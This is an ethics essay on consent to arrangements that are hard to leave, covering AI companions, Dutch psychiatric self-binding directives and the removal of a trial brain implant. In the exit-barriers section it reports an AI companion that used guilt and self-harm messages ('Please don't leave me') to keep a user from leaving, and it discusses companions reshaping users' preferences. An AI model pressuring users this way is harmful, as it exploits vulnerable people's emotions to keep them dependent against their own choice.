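# Consent to AI-managed arrangements that are hard to leave

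## What valid consent requires and what makes leaving hard

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Suppose a lonely man signs up for one and also lets it arrange his days, including when he gets up, what he cooks and whom he calls. He more or less reads the terms, and nobody pushes him. A year later he is in decent spirits and cannot imagine stopping. He agreed to this, but it is less clear whether his agreement still makes it all right for the company to carry on, particularly if the year with the companion is why he cannot imagine stopping.

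He entered an arrangement, which is an ongoing relationship, environment or commitment that a person enters by agreeing to it. It is AI-managed because an AI system runs it from day to day and adapts to him. The provider is the company that runs the service and can change or end it. People have always entered arrangements that changed them and were hard to leave, such as marriage. The question is whether the person's consent is valid, meaning that it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults who consent to an act permit what would otherwise violate their rights. Medicine has the most developed account of when consent is valid, because much of what doctors do would be assault without it.

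### The conditions of informed consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. In their 1986 chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say there may be more agreement on this list than on anything else in the literature, but they argue that it makes a poor definition. The list reflects malpractice law, which focuses on what the doctor told the patient. Yet consent doesn't always require disclosure, since a physician who needs an operation she already understands can consent to it without being told anything. Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in the substantial absence of control by others.

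Valid consent includes authorization, which people tend to leave out. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely goes along with the doctor to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without authorizing it. People who authorize something use their own right over a matter to give someone else the right to act, and they take on some of the responsibility for what follows. They can do this narrowly, for one procedure, or broadly, and Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously hand every medical decision to her doctor. The lonely man gave something like this broad authorization over his days. Most bioethicists disapprove of such blanket consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal finds it easier to accept when the patient can take the decisions back on request.

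Institutions also use the same term in a weaker sense. A hospital or a court counts consent as effective when it satisfies the rules in force, regardless of what the patient understood or intended. Faden and Beauchamp show that either kind of consent can exist without the other. In one of their examples, nineteen-year-old Carol has thought for years about giving a kidney to her twin sister and agrees to it after detailed discussion, but her authorization has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the actual patient did not. Tapping "I agree" under an app's terms of service is consent in this institutional sense. It may also be a real authorization, but the tap alone is not enough to show that. Doctors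 have not always recognized the difference. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected the term with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment.

Disclosure matters mostly because it helps people understand what they are consenting to, and that understanding need not be complete. Beauchamp and Faden ask for material information, meaning the risks a reasonable patient needs to grasp to choose among the alternatives. Even this modest standard is hard to meet with AI companions. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027, in press), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through the interaction itself and which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A provider can disclose its prices on the first day, but it cannot tell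 a user that he will stop calling his brother, because nobody knows that yet. If the arrangement turns out to be a transformative experience, one that changes his preferences and that he cannot fully understand in advance, more disclosure would not have given him that understanding.

Capacity, which the older texts call competence, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time of making it. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress describe it as a gatekeeper that separates people whose decisions others must accept from people whose decisions others may override. Capacity is specific to a task and a time, so someone who cannot manage money may still be able to decide whether to join a study. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a manic-depressive patient who lacks the capacity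 to accept or refuse treatment in an acute manic phase but may have it at other times.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think riskier decisions call for more capacity. Beauchamp and Childress reply that a risky decision need not be a difficult one, and that as the risk rises, others should instead demand more evidence before they accept that a person has capacity. They mention two applications in which less is required to refuse or leave an arrangement than to enter it. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended stronger evidence of capacity for consenting to most research than for objecting to it, and some statutes require more of a person who makes an advance directive than of one who revokes it.

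The remaining requirement is voluntariness, which means deciding free from coercion and manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening someone that she will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be if she refuses. Nobody threatened the lonely man, but an observer might worry that he had so little else. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari suggest that the allure of AI companions may make consent "illusory", and ask whether people can meaningfully consent when for many "the alternative is nothing at all".

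Having no decent alternative does not always invalidate consent. A rich patient may have to choose between an unpleasant drug and death, yet nobody concludes that her doctor must withhold the drug. One test, which the encyclopedia attributes to Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, is whether the offer adds to the person's options or reduces them. A robber who says "your money or your life" takes options away, while the doctor adds one. By that test, the man's loneliness does not void his agreement, because the companion gave him another option. The result could be different a year later if his friends have stopped calling partly because of the companion's schedule.

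Control can also come from within a person. Beauchamp and Childress describe a hospital patient with a bad disc who wanted to manage the pain with a brace, as she had done before. An eminent surgeon pressed her to sign for an operation, and although no one had threatened her, she was psychologically unable to refuse. She was ill, hopeful, frightened and deferential by temperament. They judge that she was competent to choose in general but not on that occasion.

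### Consent once and consent that continues

A patient can withdraw consent partway through a course of invasive treatment, but a man who sells his car cannot withdraw his consent a month later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this contrast and suggests that consent in medicine may serve to give patients ongoing control over what happens to them, and not just to authorize treatment once. One-time consent is needed only at the moment of agreement, while continuing consent must last as long as the other party keeps acting.

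It is not obvious which of these an AI-managed arrangement needs. An app subscription looks like a purchase, and in most commercial dealings sellers have no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. Faden and Beauchamp would keep the phrase "informed consent" for medicine and research because, they say, no significant document on the subject uses it more widely. They accept, though, that people autonomously authorize many other things, including appliance repairs. The label matters less than what the other party does afterwards. The companion is much closer to treatment than to a sale, because it acts on the man every day and adapts to how he responded the day before, while the car seller has no further business with the buyer once the car changes hands.

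Research ethics has the firmest rule about continuing consent. *The Nuremberg Code*, which American judges drew up in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, begins by making the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". Its ninth point says the subject should be free to end the experiment, but only if he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, traces much of the Code's language to Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, two physicians who helped the prosecution, and credits the judges with adding the right to withdraw. In her reading, this right gave the subject as much authority as the researcher to end the experiment.

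Under cross-examination, Ivy conceded that the right to leave an experiment may not always exist. The example was the American malaria experiments on prisoners, whose subjects were already infected and could still have malaria after they quit. The same problem applies to any arrangement that changes the person in it, because leaving does not by itself undo the change.

The current rule makes it easier to leave. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires researchers to tell each potential participant about the right "to withdraw consent to participate at any time without reprisal", so nobody has to reach a breaking point first. Withdrawal must never harm the person's standard care or relationship with the physician. If a potential participant depends on the researcher, someone independent of that relationship must ask for consent. Before a trial begins, sponsors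 must also arrange post-trial provisions for participants who will still need a beneficial and reasonably safe intervention when it ends.

These are mostly duties on other people, and without them the freedom to leave would mean little. A law with the same structure would create an exit right, meaning an enforceable claim to leave an arrangement, with duties on others to make leaving possible. Philosophers dispute whether a person can sign such a right away. The lonely man's position is quite unlike a research participant's, because if anyone asks whether he wants to continue, it will probably be the companion, which he depends on and whose provider earns money when he stays.

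### Six exit barriers

An exit barrier is anything that makes leaving harder or less likely. The term doesn't imply blame, since people sometimes want an exit barrier, such as a lease.

Contract terms are the plainest barrier to leaving. A customer on a two-year plan, for example, may have to pay a fee to cancel early. An obstructive interface instead makes leaving slow and tedious. A customer who joined with two taps may have to find a page several menus down, turn down a series of discounts and then phone during office hours to cancel. Regulators can address both barriers fairly directly, because people at the provider wrote the clause and approved the menu.

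Emotional pressure works through guilt, pity or fear. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of why people struggle to end relationships with AI companions, describes a woman whose companion told her to change her dress before a party because it would attract attention. When she wanted to break up, it sent her messages about self-harm and suicide and wrote "Please don't leave me". This is one user's account, and the system may have been playing the character as written, since he came from a novel in which he had a mental illness, but closing the app would still have been hard.

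Leaving also means losing the data, shared history and money a person has built up. The lonely man has a year of conversations with his companion, a schedule that fits him, and no need to explain who his brother is. If he can't move any of it to another service, he has to start over. Part of that loss comes with ending any relationship. Complaints about this barrier are really about the other part, which exists only because the provider chose not to let users take their records with them.

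Someone willing to put up with all of these difficulties may still stay because other people do. Suppose the companion also organizes a Thursday card game for four men who use the same service. Any of them can quit, but a man who quits alone loses his place in the game. All four might prefer to play without the service, yet each might stay because the other three do.

The remaining barrier is that the arrangement can change what the user wants. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes one participant who became less interested in talking to her boyfriend because she talked to her companion, and another who grew less concerned with finding a human partner. The study suggests that because a companion is always available and centers on the user's needs, the friction and compromise of human relationships come to feel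 less worthwhile. Two self-reports are weak evidence of cause, and the first participant may have been losing interest in her boyfriend anyway. But the explanation is plausible, and it also raises a problem for designing these systems. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that the usual approach to aligning an AI with human goals treats those goals as fixed and as coming from outside the interaction, but in a close relationship with a user, the system helps form the preferences it then satisfies.

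Changed preferences are a different kind of barrier from the other five. A fee, a buried menu, a plea, a lost archive and a card game all hinder a person who wants to leave. Removing them lets that person go, so it is also a rough test of whether they were keeping anyone in. A person whose preferences the arrangement has changed does not want to leave, so free cancellation and an exit right make no difference to him. From outside, he looks the same as someone the arrangement simply suits, since both stay and both say they are happy.

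Reflective endorsement is a deeper test of consent than contentment. The lonely man's consent might be valid if he would still approve of what he wants after informed and unpressured thought. This test draws on philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin, who define autonomy as the capacity to step back from one's desires and accept or reject them in light of higher-order preferences. An alcoholic who wants a drink but wishes he didn't fails to endorse his own desire. Beauchamp and Childress object that a strong enough desire can produce its own endorsement, as in addiction. If the companion shaped what the man wants, it may also have shaped whether he endorses that desire.

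Changed preferences do not always invalidate consent, since most good things that happen to people change what they want. Beauchamp and Childress also discuss a kind of patient, described by Agnieszka Jaworska, who had always been sure he would refuse invasive treatment at the end of life but found, when the time came, that he cared about a few extra days more than he had thought. They see no reason to call his new choice less than autonomous. *The concept of voluntary consent* goes further and rejects authenticity as a condition. It holds that an act is voluntary if the person intends it and is substantially free of controlling influences, whether or not it expresses some truer self. The question is then how the man came to want what he now wants, and in particular whether anyone steered him there.

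### Before, during and looking back

One can judge a person's consent to an arrangement before they enter it, while they are in it, or when they look back on it. In the cases that follow, these judgments disagree, so it matters which one counts, and each is flawed. Before entering, the person doesn't know what the arrangement is like, and by the time they do, it is already influencing them.

Beauchamp and Childress report a medical case in which the first two verdicts conflicted. A 28-year-old man who was diabetic, legally blind and unable to walk decided to stop kidney dialysis. Because kidney failure can alter a person's mental state, his wife and physician agreed not to restart it even if he asked for it under the influence of pain or other bodily changes. As he was dying in the hospital, he woke in pain and asked to go back on dialysis. They kept to the agreement, and he died four hours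 later. Beauchamp and Childress think the decision was understandable but probably wrong. In their view, the wife and physician should have restarted dialysis, let it clear his blood, and then found out whether he had really changed his mind. If he still wanted to die, he could have refused dialysis again.

The proposed remedy is to restore the conditions for clear thought and then ask the person again, without ranking the earlier self above the later one or the reverse. For the lonely man, the nearest equivalent might be to spend some weeks away from the companion before anyone treats his answer as final, but he would have to agree to the time away, which he does not want.

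Someone who judges the arrangement in retrospect has experienced it and may be free of its pressure, but there is a selection problem because only people who managed to leave can look back from outside. Paul and Sunstein (2025) raise a deeper problem in *As Judged by Themselves*. They argue that asking whether a choice is good for someone by that person's own judgment gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. In ten years, the lonely man may sincerely approve of having said yes, but he might have approved just as sincerely of saying no and joining a choir.

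## Psychiatric self-binding directives: agreeing now to be held later

A self-binding directive is a person's advance instruction to overrule their own later refusal, usually of psychiatric treatment. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release.

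Directives are mainly for people whose capacity to make decisions comes and goes. In bipolar disorder, periods of depression alternate with mania, a state of high energy in which some people stop sleeping, spend their savings and see no reason to take medication. After recovering, they may regret much of what they did. After a few episodes, they can often predict how the next one will go, including that they will refuse help.

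### How a directive works under Dutch law

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, when its Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care came into force. Very few other countries have similar provisions. Suppose a Dutch teacher with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes and each time refused medication until she was ill enough for a court to order it. She is now well and wants treatment to start sooner next time.

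She drafts the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. The law, as published on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, requires her to be at least sixteen and able to weigh her own interests in the matter, and an independent expert, normally a physician, must certify that she can. The directive must describe the circumstances in which she should receive compulsory care, what that care may include, how long it may last and when it must stop. It must also give an expiry date and name the relatives or friends to contact. For example, she might accept admission and one particular drug for up to three weeks if she goes three nights without sleep and makes a large withdrawal from her savings. She signs the directive with the clinician and the medical director, the psychiatrist who handles the institution's legal procedures.

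The following spring her sister notices the signs and calls the clinic. If the teacher refuses admission, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorize the treatment before the clinician can admit her, as Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. A public prosecutor brings the request to the judge. Once the judge agrees, staff can admit and medicate her over her objections, within the limits of the authorization. Afterwards she and her clinician can review what happened and rewrite the directive.

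She may also revoke it, but only by repeating the steps that created it, including the capacity check. She would probably fail that check during a manic episode, which makes the directive binding. This requirement reverses the rule in the statutes that make revoking easier.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

In late 2017, Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed 932 people with a self-reported clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder, whom they reached through the charity Bipolar UK (*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 2021). They asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that they want others to respect their care plan even if they no longer agree with it during an episode, and 77 percent said definitely or probably yes. When asked why, 565 people gave reasons clear enough to use. Of these, 82 percent were in favor, partly because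 undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers.

Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89 percent wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13 percent mentioned practical benefits, such as faster treatment or less risk. Most supporters, then, were arguing that they could not make the decision properly when ill, not that treatment would be good for them whatever they thought of it at the time. Some also saw a directive as a way to stay in charge. One wrote, "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed" (British usage for detaining someone under the Mental Health Act), and added that this gave the power back to the writer.

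The 65 people who rejected directives, 12 percent of those who gave reasons, had varied and partly conflicting objections. About half had logistical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Forty percent said their thinking during illness is still valid, and the same share said overruling them would be disrespectful or would violate their rights. One respondent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to push for a directive that covered mania as well as depression. Another had a controlling family and feared being committed to the plan forever. A few instead trusted doctors to judge the situation at the time and did not want an old document to get in the way.

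The percentages are weak evidence of how common these views are. Bipolar UK wrote to 20,134 people, and 1,131 (5.6 percent) completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. Most respondents were white British women, many of them with degrees, and people who want nothing to do with psychiatry probably don't join the mailing list. The question began with the remark that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and it didn't mention force. The reasons respondents gave are more informative, because a third of those who explained their answer had been formally detained at least once. The share was higher among supporters (36 percent) than among opponents (25 percent).

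### Benefits and failures in practice

The British respondents were judging an idea, whereas *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with seven Dutch service users who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. Earlier treatment was another. One user never became dangerous enough to meet the usual standard for compulsory admission, so nobody could have stepped in without a directive. A psychologist described a patient who took about twice as long to recover when medication started late. Directives sometimes made force unnecessary, because patients accepted treatment voluntarily when clinicians reminded them of what they had written.

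When directives failed, the reasons were often mundane. One woman had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward about the directive. Another user's sister phoned to warn that things were going wrong, but the team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks the sister was proved right. In a third case everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorization did not come through within three days. A psychiatrist worried about letting a patient write a wish list that the hospital would discard as soon as the preferred drug was out of stock. Patients who find that nobody followed their directive may trust their clinicians less than if they had never written one.

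German law does not allow people to arrange their own compulsory treatment, so the 22 participants in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) had to imagine such an arrangement. The service users particularly wanted protection from shame and guilt. One had destroyed a lot of things while manic and often wished that colleagues had succeeded in having a guardian appointed. Service users and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even when involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. Participants also worried about misuse. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and saying it was time to use it.

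In England and Wales, people can use a directive to request an assessment, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compared research from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. People in all three countries hoped for more control and earlier help, and worried about undue influence and whether capacity would be judged correctly. Dutch and British participants also worried more than Germans about finding a bed. In 2021 the UK had 0.34 psychiatric beds per thousand inhabitants, compared with 1.30 in Germany.

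Participants in these studies rarely raised the deeper objections that philosophers and lawyers make. This is only weak evidence that those objections matter less in practice, because the Dutch users all had directives already and three of the seven worked for mental health institutions. The sample did not include people who had considered a directive and decided against it.

No one yet knows whether directives improve outcomes. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, review the Dutch law as a whole and report that coercion has not fallen since 2020, although reducing it was a central goal. They give no outcome figures for people with directives, and very few people have completed one. The government's 2022 evaluation, summarized in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, concluded that the law was not yet meeting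 its aims and that its procedures took up time clinicians could have spent with patients.

The slowest part is the court procedure, which can take more than four weeks according to Scholten and colleagues, while a manic episode can develop within days. Some of the same researchers have proposed that a psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. The government chose a different solution in a draft bill, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Voorstel van wet*. It sent the bill to the Dutch Supreme Court for advice in May 2025, according to Hoge Raad's *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. Under the draft, a clinician could start temporary compulsory care as soon as the prosecutor has filed the request, without waiting for the ruling. But the patient would have to meet the general criteria for compulsory care as well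 as those in her directive, and the general criteria include serious harm or a considerable risk of it. The bill would make activation faster but seems to remove much of the reason to have a directive, at least for someone like the Dutch user who never becomes dangerous enough to qualify.

### Who has authority during illness

The teacher asked for treatment in October but refuses it in April. One argument for following the October instruction is that it came from her authentic self. On this view, her long-held wishes, which fit her deeper values, are more truly hers than the wishes she has while manic, so overruling the April refusal respects her autonomy.

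Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) reject this argument in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. They point out that people change, and that nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. A wish is not foreign to someone just because it is impulsive or harmful. They suspect that observers first decide which choice would turn out better and then call it authentic, so that "the tail of consequence wags the dog of authenticity". The British respondent who valued being manic is a good example, since that person doesn't regard mania as foreign even when well.

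A different argument avoids ranking the two selves. The October instruction counts because in April the teacher lacks the capacity to make this decision. Somebody has to decide for her, and her own earlier instruction is a better guide than a doctor's guess. Most respondents in the British survey seemed to assume something like this. The argument also resembles what Beauchamp and Childress recommended for the dialysis patient. If the teacher recovers and still thinks her April refusal was right, she can revoke the directive so nobody can use it next time.

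The capacity argument has a problem with timing. Directives are useful because they allow treatment at the first signs of relapse, but at that point the person may still have capacity, and Scholten and colleagues consider it impermissible to override a refusal by someone who does. Gergel and colleagues reply that respondents described a clear shift into distorted thinking, and that only twelve people worried that others might act on a directive too early. This reply is not very strong, because respondents were recalling full episodes, whereas clinicians have to decide at the beginning of one. A Dutch user whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement" admitted that it was hard to tell when excitement became hypomania, a milder form of mania.

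Potthoff and colleagues' participants suggested having two psychiatrists assess capacity, one of them independent. That would catch some mistakes, but two careful psychiatrists would still be unsure in some cases. Some theorists would let a directive apply whether or not the person has capacity, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial model. Lundahl and colleagues take the opposite position, that doctors should presume capacity until they can show otherwise, and that doubt about it can never justify detention, even if the patient agreed to detention beforehand.

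The disagreement is about who may decide which mistake about the teacher's capacity is worse. If the psychiatrists wrongly conclude that she lacks capacity, she spends some days in a hospital she was entitled to refuse, but she may lose her savings or her job if they wrongly conclude that she has it. She has been through both mania and compulsory treatment, so it seems reasonable to let her choose in advance which risk she would rather run. The directive would then settle doubtful cases, but would not authorize anyone to overrule her when she plainly understands what she is refusing.

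The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to the whole approach. According to Gergel and colleagues, it rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants governments to abolish both capacity assessment and involuntary treatment, but it also says that all persons with disabilities have the right to plan in advance. Gergel and colleagues answer that many people with bipolar disorder want to arrange their own involuntary treatment, and that human rights advocates should take their views into account. Support from some patients cannot show that involuntary treatment is compatible with the rights of others who never asked for it. But a ban on all involuntary treatment would also stop people from carrying out plans they made for themselves, which is a problem for the committee's position.

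The committee's worry about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. Gloeckler and colleagues note that Dutch law requires a capacity check for a psychiatric directive but not for other advance directives. Dutch doctors can also override a psychiatric patient's advance refusal of treatment if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. She can therefore commit herself to treatment in advance but cannot reliably refuse it. If directives exist to give patients control, it is odd for the law to enforce only the instructions that doctors are likely to agree with. German law does nearly the opposite, upholding an advance refusal even during involuntary commitment but not allowing anyone to order their own compulsory treatment.

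### The case of borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder often have rapid mood changes and strong impulses to harm themselves. Lundahl and colleagues describe patients in Stockholm who come to a psychiatric emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear giving in to suicidal impulses if they are free to leave. Swedish law has no provision for this, but most of the psychiatrists in the group's earlier studies had seen it happen.

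Lundahl and colleagues argue that hospitals should refuse. These patients usually keep their capacity even in a crisis, so a hospital that held a patient who asked to leave the next day would be overruling a competent person. It is also doubtful that detention helps. British guidelines warn that taking over responsibility may weaken a patient's ability to look after herself, and some studies link the use of crisis services and hospital admission to later suicide. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that those studies did not look specifically at compulsory care for this group. People who need crisis services most often were also probably at higher risk to begin with. Still, no good evidence shows that admission protects these patients from suicide.

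The patient's request deserves more weight than this suggests, since she knows the impulses well, expects them to pass and is asking for only a short stay. People do bind their competent later selves in small ways, for example by paying for limits on their own app use. But a hospital that detains someone may also restrain and medicate her. Justifying that despite a competent refusal would require much better evidence of benefit than the hospital has. Lundahl and colleagues leave open whether such contracts are justified for other diagnoses, and allow that the argument may work for mania, where people do lose capacity.

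### What makes the binding defensible, and whether an AI could do it

A Dutch-style directive is defensible for someone like the teacher because she knows the state from experience, the state passes, she sets the terms herself, disinterested people enforce them, and there is review. Suppose she would rather avoid hospitals and courts and asks an AI system to hold her to her terms instead. It helps her draft the rules and monitors her sleep, messages and bank account. When the signs appear, it blocks purchases over 100 euros and stops her from contacting her ex-husband, and it does not lift the ban just because she asks.

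The teacher has been manic three times, so she knows what mania is like. One Dutch user said that each episode had taught her something she could add to her directive, and an AI with records of the teacher's earlier episodes could help her do the same. But the teacher has never had software refuse to let her spend her own money, so the first ban should be short, and she should revise the terms once she knows what it is like. Someone who has never had an episode, and who accepts a ban because the AI predicts that he will overspend, would have much less idea what he was agreeing to.

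Mania ends, so a ban tied to an episode can end with it. But her wish to call her ex-husband may have nothing to do with mania. If they become friends again over the winter, a ban written in October would hold her to an opinion she no longer has. Dutch law deals with this by requiring a maximum duration and an expiry date, which also keep people from signing away their freedom permanently. If the lonely man signed a directive that kept him with his AI companion whenever he wanted to quit, his wish to quit might never pass, and there would be no recovery after which someone could ask him whether he still agreed to it.

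Whether the terms are her own depends on how they are drafted. A Dutch patient can ask a patient advocate for advice and help with drafting, and one psychologist described a case in which the professionals and the patient's partner were supposed to monitor each other's influence. Nobody checks an AI that drafts alone. It could lead her toward a stricter ban by suggesting figures that she then accepts. It would be worse if the idea itself came from the AI. If the lonely man's companion proposed, after a quarrel, that he block his brother for six months, the terms would hardly be his own even if he typed every word.

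The hypothetical AI does worst on disinterested enforcement. Under Dutch law, different people help with the draft, certify capacity, examine the patient, bring the request and rule on it. This is slow, but it prevents any one person's mistake or interest from deciding the outcome. The AI would do all of these jobs for a provider that earns money while she subscribes and may gain if she has fewer other people to talk to. It would help if the AI only watched for the signs and reported them, and her sister and her psychiatrist decided together whether the ban should start.

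An AI would be much better than a Dutch court at acting in time, and it would not overlook a directive for a week. But its speed makes the capacity problem worse, because it could detect three bad nights before anyone had reason to doubt her judgment. The ban doesn't bind her if the AI lifts it whenever she asks, but if the AI refuses, it has in effect ruled on her capacity. It would be better for the AI to hold her purchases for a day while a person who knows her talks to her and decides, much like the 24-hour hearing the Dutch researchers proposed. That person need not be a judge, because a spending limit is far milder than forced medication. But no ban should stop her from reaching her sister, her psychiatrist or a lawyer, or from paying the lawyer.

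## A brain implant its user wanted to keep

When Rita Leggett agreed to a brain implant in 2010, only a few people had ever lived with one like it. She had nothing comparable to go on, unlike the Dutch teacher, who had already been manic three times when she wrote her directive. Leggett was 49, an Australian single mother of four who had had epilepsy all her life. During one seizure she fell down a flight of stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. After another, people accused her teenage sons of beating her. According to Christine Kenneally's *New Yorker* article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), Leggett did not hesitate when her neurologist asked whether she would join a trial run by NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. She had the operation two months later.

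### How the implant worked

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, and NeuroVista wanted to test whether a machine could predict one. A surgeon laid sixteen electrodes on the surface of Leggett's brain and ran wires under her skin to a transmitter in her chest, which sent the readings to a unit she carried on her belt. For the first couple of months, the participants' readings were so strange that the researchers almost gave up, until they realized that the brain was reacting to the surgery. Laboratory computers then analyzed Leggett's readings, and after about half a dozen of her typical seizures, the researchers could tune the prediction algorithm to her brain. From then on, a red light warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure.

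The implant predicted seizures but could not stop them, so Leggett decided how to respond. She usually took a dose of clonazepam, an anti-seizure drug. She had been having about three seizures a month. During the two years of the trial she had none, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023). Most participants did less well. Ten of the fifteen completed the trial, and the predictions were remarkably good for three of them.

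Leggett started to drive and to see people. She tried online dating, met a man from another state and married him. She left the unit off for the ceremony because it did not go with her dress. She had never had a self she could trust, and she talked about the implant as if it were a partner. "We were calibrated together," she told Kenneally. "We became one."

### Whether she agreed to the removal

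By 2013 NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not raise more, partly because brain surgery made investors uneasy. The implant's battery lasted about three years, and once the company closed, nobody would replace the battery or repair a broken lead. Leggett offered to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. Her implant was still removed, and she was the last participant to have the surgery.

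Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, write that the removal "robbed" Leggett of capacities she had gained, and that the company dismissed her objections. Cook also co-wrote the original trial report, so this criticism comes partly from inside the trial. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) likewise call the removal non-voluntary in the title of their paper, *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (removal of a brain-computer interface). But Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of the research on removal, report that she consented in the end. In Kenneally's account, which falls between these views, Leggett was grateful for everyone's sympathy, and they let her keep the implant for as long as possible, but the company's collapse made removal inevitable.

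These accounts mostly agree about what happened. Leggett objected, offered money, ran out of alternatives and made the drive to Melbourne for the operation. The accounts disagree about whether agreeing in those circumstances counts as consent. It probably does by the test Miller and Wertheimer apply to offers, because the surgeon who offered to remove the implant did not reduce her options; the one she wanted had disappeared with the company. Her agreement can make the operation permissible without settling whether somebody wronged her earlier by letting her come to depend on a device that nobody had arranged to maintain.

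Gilbert, Ienca and Cook make a stronger claim, based on human rights. In their view, a new person emerged from the union of Leggett and the implant. The woman who signed up in 2010 could consent to putting it in, but only the new person could consent to taking it out, so doctors have to ask at least twice. Removing it without that second consent would violate the right to mental integrity, which they take from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a proposed "neuro-right" to the continuity of one's mental life. Ienca compares such a removal to taking out an organ without permission and would allow it only if medically necessary. The Charter doesn't apply to a trial in Australia, so in Leggett's case the argument is moral, not legal.

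The obvious reply is that she had consented to a trial. The first-in-human study was designed to test whether the device was safe and could predict seizures, and nobody had promised her a permanent treatment. Consent forms for such trials may state that the device will be removed at the end. If hers did, and she understood it, then she received what she had agreed to, and for three years she received much more.

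That reply answers a claim that the company broke a promise, but it cannot justify the operation. Removal is surgery, and a surgeon needs the patient's permission on the day of the operation. The teacher's directive could overrule her because she had lost capacity, whereas Leggett had not. Zhao and Lin (2026) point out in *Consent in flux* that an advance statement does not normally bind a competent person who has since changed her mind. They distinguish whether her consent was valid when she gave it from whether it still settles the matter once she knows what living with the implant is like. Consent can be valid when given and still not settle the matter later. Leggett was therefore entitled to refuse the removal, but refusing would have left her with a dying battery and electrodes that nobody looked after.

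It seems more accurate to say that one woman gained an ability, built a life around it and lost it than to say that a new person came into being. If a new person had existed only until the implant came out, the woman who wept in front of Kenneally in 2020 would not have been the one who was robbed. Her husband, who had married the woman with the implant, would also have been married to someone else after the operation, which nobody thinks. Cassinadri and Ienca's argument doesn't require a new person. They consider both the theory of the extended mind, on which a reliable device can literally be part of someone's thinking, and the more usual view that the mind stays inside the head. In a BMJ blog post about their paper, they argue that the removal violated her right to psychological continuity on either view, because the implant played a critical role in the mental states that shaped her identity.

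### Who should have kept it running

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Karolinska Institute, thinks that trial participants should have the right to leave at any time and have an implant removed. He thinks they should also have the right to keep an implant that benefits them, free of charge. *The ethics of explantation* (Hansson, 2021) concludes that nobody should run a trial if patients would have to give up working implants at the end for lack of money. Part of the argument is that an implant that does the work of an organ becomes something like a body part, and the patient has an inalienable right to it. Leggett's implant is a doubtful case, since no organ predicts seizures. She felt that it was part of her, but Hansson says that feeling isn't enough, because people might feel the same about a smartphone. The duty in the Declaration of Helsinki to arrange post-trial provisions in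 advance seems a better basis for her claim to keep the implant, because it depends only on her still needing something that had helped her.

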